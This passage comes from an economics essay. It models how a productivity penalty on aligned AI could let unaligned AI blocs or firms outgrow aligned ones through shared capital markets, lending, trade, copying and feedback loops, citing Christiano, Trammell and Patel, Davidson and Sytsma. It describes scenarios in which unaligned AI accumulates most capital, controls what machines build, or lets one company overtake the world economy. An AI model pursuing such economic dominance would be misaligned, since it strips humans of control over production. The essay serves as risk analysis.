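The most direct sign would be a fall in the human work that goes into a new robot, chip or power station, which economists could add up, including the work of suppliers. If that total fell towards zero, capital could soon grow without more workers, even in a country where most people still had jobs in care or teaching. Another useful measure would be how long a robot takes to produce its own value in new machines. If a robot took ten years to do this but wore out in eight, an economy run by robots could not grow however much it saved.

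The return on capital would also be informative, but only over several years. In the extreme scenario, the return rises because demand for machines grows faster than firms can build them. When Korinek and colleagues assume that firms can supply any amount of capital at the usual return, the return stays at 6.5% and labour's share falls to 49% instead of 45%. So a few years of high returns and a falling labour share could reflect a shortage of machines. If the return stayed high after the capital stock had grown many times faster than the workforce, it would be much harder to argue that capital has diminishing returns.

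Another sign would be a lasting rise in the share of income going to computers and robots while their prices kept falling, which would suggest an elasticity above one. The fall in prices matters because a boom in chip prices could raise the share for a while without any change in the elasticity. Repeating Jones and Tonetti's measurement of automation with recent data could also show whether machines are taking over 2% of the remaining tasks each year or closer to the 5% to 7% needed in the AK example.

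Wages for physical work may be the easiest sign to follow of whether capital still needs human labour to grow. In the extreme scenario, wages outside office and professional jobs end up 34% higher than they would have been without AI, because those workers are still scarce. If output and capital were growing as fast as in that scenario but the wages of electricians and builders had stopped rising, machines would probably be replacing those workers too.

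## What happens when aligned and unaligned AI trade or share a capital market?

The analysis so far assumes that each bloc builds its machines from its own saving and uses them at home. In the Solow model, this isolation protects the aligned bloc, because each machine earns more when the bloc has fewer machines per worker. If the blocs share a capital market, owners of unaligned machines can hire the aligned bloc's workers instead. The return on capital then depends on the market's total capital, so a group that falls behind doesn't earn a higher return for having few machines.

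### One return for everyone

Suppose two groups of investors own machines in the same market and live entirely on what the machines earn. One group runs its machines only on aligned AI. Let *r* be the gross return on an unaligned machine, which is its yearly earnings before wear, divided by its price. An aligned machine does less work, so it earns only (1−τ)*r*.

If both groups save a fraction *s* of their income, the unaligned group's wealth grows at *sr* − δ and the aligned group's at *s*(1−τ)*r* − δ. The aligned group's wealth, relative to its rival's, therefore shrinks every year at the rate

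τsr

With a saving rate of 30%, a return of 15% and a penalty of 10%, the aligned group's wealth grows 0.45 percentage points a year more slowly than the unaligned group's, so the ratio of its wealth to theirs halves in about 154 years. If the groups start out equal, the aligned one owns 39% of their combined wealth after a century and under 10% after five centuries. In Christiano's example, the unaligned 1% would take about 1,020 years at this rate to catch up with the other 99%.

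This happens even if total output follows the Solow model. Suppose production also needs land, so that capital has diminishing returns, and landowners spend all their rent. In steady growth, capital grows as fast as output, so *sr* must equal the growth rate plus depreciation. The figures above would fit an economy that grows by 1.5% and loses 3% of its machines each year. The aligned group's relative loss is then about τ(*g* + δ) a year, the same as in an AK economy. Diminishing returns slow capital accumulation equally for both groups. If a quarter of all machines wore out each year and growth stayed at 1.5%, the aligned group's relative wealth would halve in about 26 years.

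As in the AK example, the aligned group could keep up by saving more. It could also buy shares in firms that use unaligned AI and earn the full return. Its wealth would then keep pace, but unaligned AI would be running the machines, and the group would depend on the courts, or on the AI's continuing need for investors, to get its money.

Lending raises the same problem. Suppose an unaligned AI borrows one machine for every machine it owns, and pays the aligned owner 13.5%, which is what aligned AI would have earned with it. The unaligned AI earns 15% on its own machine and keeps another 1.5% from the borrowed one. The aligned group's relative wealth then halves in 77 years instead of 154. If many unaligned AIs compete to borrow, they bid the payment up towards 15%, and the aligned group loses little relative wealth, though it no longer controls what the machines do.

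The penalty might instead apply to a whole country. If a small country allows only aligned AI, investors move capital abroad until the return at home matches the return elsewhere. With a capital share of one third and a 10% productivity penalty, the country's capital, output and wages all end up 14.6% lower. An isolated Solow economy would lose the same share of output, but the loss can happen much sooner here because investors can move capital abroad faster than an isolated country's capital stock shrinks through depreciation. The country's savers lose nothing on their investments, so the whole loss falls on workers and landowners. With a capital share of 0.95, 88% of the capital leaves, and if capital had constant returns, all of it would leave.

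### How wages and rents limit the loss

The aligned group's relative wealth stops shrinking if the group has enough income from sources other than capital. Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1969 that wealth evens out over time in a Solow economy where everyone earns the same wage and saves the same fraction of income. Savings from a given wage increase a small fortune by a larger percentage than a large one, so small fortunes grow faster.

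The same force works against an alignment penalty. Take an aligned group that is too small to affect the market return and earns the same wages per person as everyone else. In the Solow steady state, a fraction α of other people's saving comes from capital income and the rest from wages. The penalty reduces only the part from capital. The group's wealth per person settles at the following fraction of everyone else's:

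(1−α)/(1−α(1−τ))

Its income settles at the same fraction. The table compares this with the isolated case, for a penalty of 10%.

| Capital share | Aligned income relative to rival's, separate economies | Aligned income relative to rival's, one capital market |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 85.4% | 95.2% |
| 0.6 | 76.8% | 87.0% |
| 0.8 | 59.0% | 71.4% |
| 0.95 | 12.2% | 34.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.003% | 9.2% |
| 1 | falls towards 0% | falls towards 0% |

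As long as people earn wages, a shared market is better for the aligned group than isolation. In a separate economy, the penalty also lowers the productivity of labour, and wages fall further as capital becomes scarce. In a shared market, aligned people's wages depend on everyone's capital, including the unaligned group's. The same formula applies if land takes the place of labour, provided the aligned group owns its share of the land and doesn't sell it.

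The result is harsher if people choose how much to save. Robert Becker showed in 1980 that when households differ in patience and cannot borrow against future wages, the most patient ones eventually own all the capital. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, get a similar outcome from differences in investment ability. Everyone in their model faces the same market return, but one group has higher costs of holding capital, which is mathematically equivalent to being less patient. The better investors accumulate capital until the return falls to the minimum that keeps them saving. That return is too low for the other group, which ends up with no capital.

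Both groups' consumption nevertheless grows at the same rate, as long as labour's share of income is stable. If wages are two thirds of income and the aligned group supplies all the labour, it receives two thirds of all income even though it owns none of the machines, but the unaligned group decides what the machines build.

Wages stop protecting the aligned group if automation is fast enough to push workers' share of income towards zero, although workers' consumption keeps rising. If automation is faster still, both groups hold capital again, because the poorer investors can no longer live on wages alone. With a return of 15%, a 10% penalty and a fairly typical willingness to postpone consumption (an elasticity of 0.5), the aligned group's consumption relative to the unaligned group's would halve about every 92 years. In a rough calibration, Bond and Kremens find that American automation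 is currently too slow for this.

Taxes could replace wages as a source of protection. In the same model, a government can guarantee workers a fixed share of income either by taxing capital and paying everyone a basic income or by slowing automation. The tax slows growth less. Suppose capital produces half its own value each year, depreciation and the discount rate are both 5%, and the elasticities between tasks and between consumption and leisure are both 0.5. The economy would grow by 20% a year without either policy. Guaranteeing workers a fifth of income would cut this to 15% with the tax, or 11% with slower automation. But the tax helps the aligned group only if that group can collect it from unaligned AI.

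It is also uncertain who will receive the income that workers earned before machines replaced them. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households receive it according to their wealth when transformative AI arrives. In the baseline, a household with 10% less wealth gets 10% less of the AI labour. If the allocation instead depends on the square of wealth, it gets 19% less, and with the fourth power it gets 34% less. Under this assumption, a group whose wealth had been reduced by an alignment penalty before the transition would permanently lose part of its income.

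Maresca finds that households save more before AI arrives, to secure a larger share of AI labour. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. If everyone saves more, nobody's share grows, but a group with a lower return would find it harder to keep up. However, the model assumes a fixed amount of AI labour. If people could keep building more, their wealth when AI arrived would matter less than how fast they invested afterwards.

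### When machines earn all the income

Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that inequality tends to rise without limit because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past, when extra capital lowered returns and raised wages. They expect him to be right once machines can do all the work, because extra capital will no longer have those effects.

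After full automation, inequality would stabilise only if everyone saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks to their wealth. Even then, Trammell and Patel suggest, the Gini coefficient for income might be 0.95, where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person receives everything. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If some people keep saving a larger fraction of their income or earning a higher return, their share of income keeps growing. An alignment penalty would have this effect because it is a lasting difference in returns.

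Human investors already earn different returns. Large funds can pay for better managers and invest in private firms that are closed to the public. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. If the best AI companies stay private, a wealthy group using aligned AI might earn more than a poor group using unaligned AI, despite the efficiency penalty.

Caution can also reduce a group's share of wealth. The Kelly rule gives the level of risk that maximises the expected logarithm of an investor's wealth. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investment options, investors who roughly follow this rule almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. Under textbook assumptions, an investor who takes half the Kelly level of risk gives up a quarter of the extra growth that risky assets offer. An aligned AI whose users want it to be careful with their savings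 could therefore fall behind even if it were just as good at picking investments. Taking too much risk also reduces growth, so an unaligned AI doesn't gain simply by being reckless.

Trammell and Patel also expect poor countries to stop catching up. Today these countries can grow quickly by importing machines for workers who have few, but they lose that advantage once machines no longer need workers. Countries' relative incomes per person then stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Likewise, an aligned group that later removes its penalty does not catch up with its rival. If the group in the first example had the 10% penalty for fifty years and then eliminated it, its wealth would remain about 20% below its rival's.

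Land and other natural resources would eventually give the aligned group some protection. They earn only about 5% of income now, and at that share the table gives the aligned group an income about a third of its rival's. Trammell and Patel presume that the share will rise to 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but it may stay low for a long time, and the aligned group might sell its land before it rises. Foreigners already own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

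A tax on capital could limit these gaps, but full automation would make it harder to collect. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and the investor sends all new investment to the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first in about a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes less than a year. A rule requiring aligned AI would have the same effect as a tax if it lowered returns. The country that attracted the capital might also soon be too large for the others to punish.

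A commenter on the essay doubted that rich people's descendants would inherit much. Rapid technical change creates new kinds of capital, and AI systems would understand these better than human owners, so AIs might end up owning most of them. An aligned AI that invested on its users' behalf would reduce this problem. Christiano gave Wei Dai much the same answer.

### Trade and copying

Blocs can trade goods without sharing a capital market. Under constant returns, a penalty on making machines compounds, while a penalty on making consumer goods does not. An aligned bloc that is 10% worse at making machines could therefore make consumer goods and trade them for its rival's machines, if it trusted machines designed by an unaligned AI.

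If each bloc makes goods the other cannot, trade also shifts prices in favour of the slower-growing bloc. Suppose the world always spends half its income on each bloc's goods. If the unaligned bloc's output grows faster, its goods become cheaper relative to the aligned bloc's, and each bloc still receives half of world income. But this protection fails if the unaligned bloc can make good substitutes for its imports, and AI that can do any job could probably learn to make most of them.

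When growth is hyperbolic, the largest economy pulls ahead, but countries that trade extensively can count as one economy. In his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Tom Davidson points out that such countries grow together. The United States has about 25% of world output, so if all the other countries traded among themselves, their combined 75% would outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

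Davidson finds it plausible that one country could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise during the transition to advanced AI would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

In the earlier hyperbolic example, a 10% alignment penalty raises the threshold from half to 52.6%. An aligned majority spread over many countries has the advantage of size only if those countries trade with each other. It also has to keep a small unaligned rival out of that trade, because a rival that trades freely with the majority shares in its growth.

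Keeping unaligned AI out of trade would be expensive because no country can make everything it needs. Making computer chips, for example, takes firms in many countries. Forethought gives the illustration of a sudden end to trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. An economy that doubles every year would soon make up that loss, and a gradual separation would hurt less. A bloc with more than half of world output could also threaten to separate in order to negotiate better terms.

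The majority might not stay together either. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson thinks a government could stop its citizens from splitting off, and that a shared ideology might hold an alliance together.

Davidson doubts that anyone would outgrow the world, mainly because a leader has to discover new technology, while followers can copy it by studying what the leader sells. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. A company that sells access to its AI lets others train on the answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. The leader's government could forbid such sales, but its companies would lose the revenue and compete to get around the ban.

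Production might spread abroad as well. If American companies lead in AI, their systems will still need the workers and factories that already exist elsewhere. An American AI might direct German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation of robots there. Davidson concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying, and is unsure whether even that would succeed.

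Copying could also hurt an aligned majority, because a small unaligned AI could copy the majority's technology and use it without the efficiency penalty. Secrecy would therefore help the majority more than it would help its rival.

An unaligned AI that starts with a small part of the economy is perhaps more like a company than a country. Forethought considers a company with $1 trillion of physical capital and a temporary monopoly on the best AI, when the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would overtake everyone else in nine months. Davidson expected the doubling time to be about a year when AI first matches human ability, but later thought that faster doubling was more plausible if AI software had first improved rapidly.

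Even a temporary lead has permanent effects if the leader can claim resources that nobody owns. Most of the sun's energy is one such resource, since less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth.

### A model with feedback between the blocs

Sytsma modelled copying and feedback together. The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: how much better the leader's AI is (*x*), how much more widely the leader uses it (*z*), and how much more hardware the leader has (*h*). The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0.1 means the leader is roughly 10% ahead. With the letters simplified, the equations are:

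change in x = head start + ax + bz

change in z = head start + cx + dz − hardware shortage

change in h = head start + my + jh

The income gap is *y*. If *a* is negative, the follower copies technology faster than the leader can build on its lead. If *a* is positive, better AI helps the leader improve AI even faster. *b* measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and *c* measures how much better AI leads to wider use. In the hardware equation, *m* measures how much of a higher income goes into extra hardware. The shortage term slows the spread of AI when the leader lacks the hardware to run it. Each head start lasts between three months and two years and then fades.

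When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close if

a + d < 0 and ad > bc

The left side of the second condition measures how strong the forces that close the gaps are, and the right side measures how strong the loop between better AI and wider use is. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, *a* and *d* are both −0.25, *b* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.1. The lead fades because *ad* (0.0625) is greater than *bc* (0.005). In another, *a* and *d* are both −0.2, and *b* and *c* are both 0.9. The follower copies technology quickly, but the lead grows because *ad* (0.04) is less than *bc* (0.81).

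Hardware shortages slow the leader but do not necessarily let the follower catch up. The leader can use its higher income to buy more hardware, use more AI, and learn more from it, which raises its income again. If this loop is strong enough, the shortage protects the leader's lead.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing the unknown numbers at random from wide ranges and assuming that AI can replace human labour perfectly. The gap between leader and follower closed in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years. When capital adjusted quickly, a hundredfold gap emerged in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% with a two-year head start.

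These percentages depend on the inputs Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so in about five eighths of the runs better AI sped up its own improvement by assumption. Those runs account for 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Almost all the other gaps came from the hardware loop, and only two came from the loop between better AI and wider use.

The follower's ability to limit the gap also depended on what caused it. In one test, the follower restricted the leader's access to chips, its learning and its investment once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. Strong restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs where *a* was negative, but in only about 12% of those where it was positive. Acting earlier raised the success rate in the positive runs to about 25%.

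Sytsma assumed that alignment succeeds and that every head start is temporary, so the model has no alignment penalty. Adding a lasting one is an extension of the model, not one of its results. Suppose the aligned bloc is the follower, and its technology would fall behind by an extra 0.01 a year because its research is less effective. Suppose also that *a* is −0.14, which means that copying alone would halve the gap in about five years. If use has no effect on technology, the gap stops widening when copying recovers as much each year as the penalty takes away:

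0.01 = 0.14x

This gives a gap of about 0.07, so the aligned bloc's technology ends up about 7% behind. If the bloc had to align each copied system before using it, and so closed only 5% of the gap a year, its technology would end up 18% behind. If *a* were +0.05, the gap would keep growing. The unaligned bloc's technology would be 41% ahead after twenty years and more than nine times as good after fifty.

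Feedback too weak to make the gap grow forever can still make it much larger. The table keeps *a* at −0.14, sets *d* to −0.2, and assumes hardware is plentiful and capital adjusts quickly.

| Value of both b and c | Aligned technology relative to rival's | Aligned income relative to rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 93% |
| 0.10 | 89% | 85% |
| 0.15 | 70% | 53% |
| 0.17 | falls towards 0% | falls towards 0% |

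Raising the feedback slightly, from 0.15 to 0.17, increases the bloc's loss from about half its income to unlimited. Sytsma drew both numbers from between 0 and 1 because no evidence exists to estimate them.
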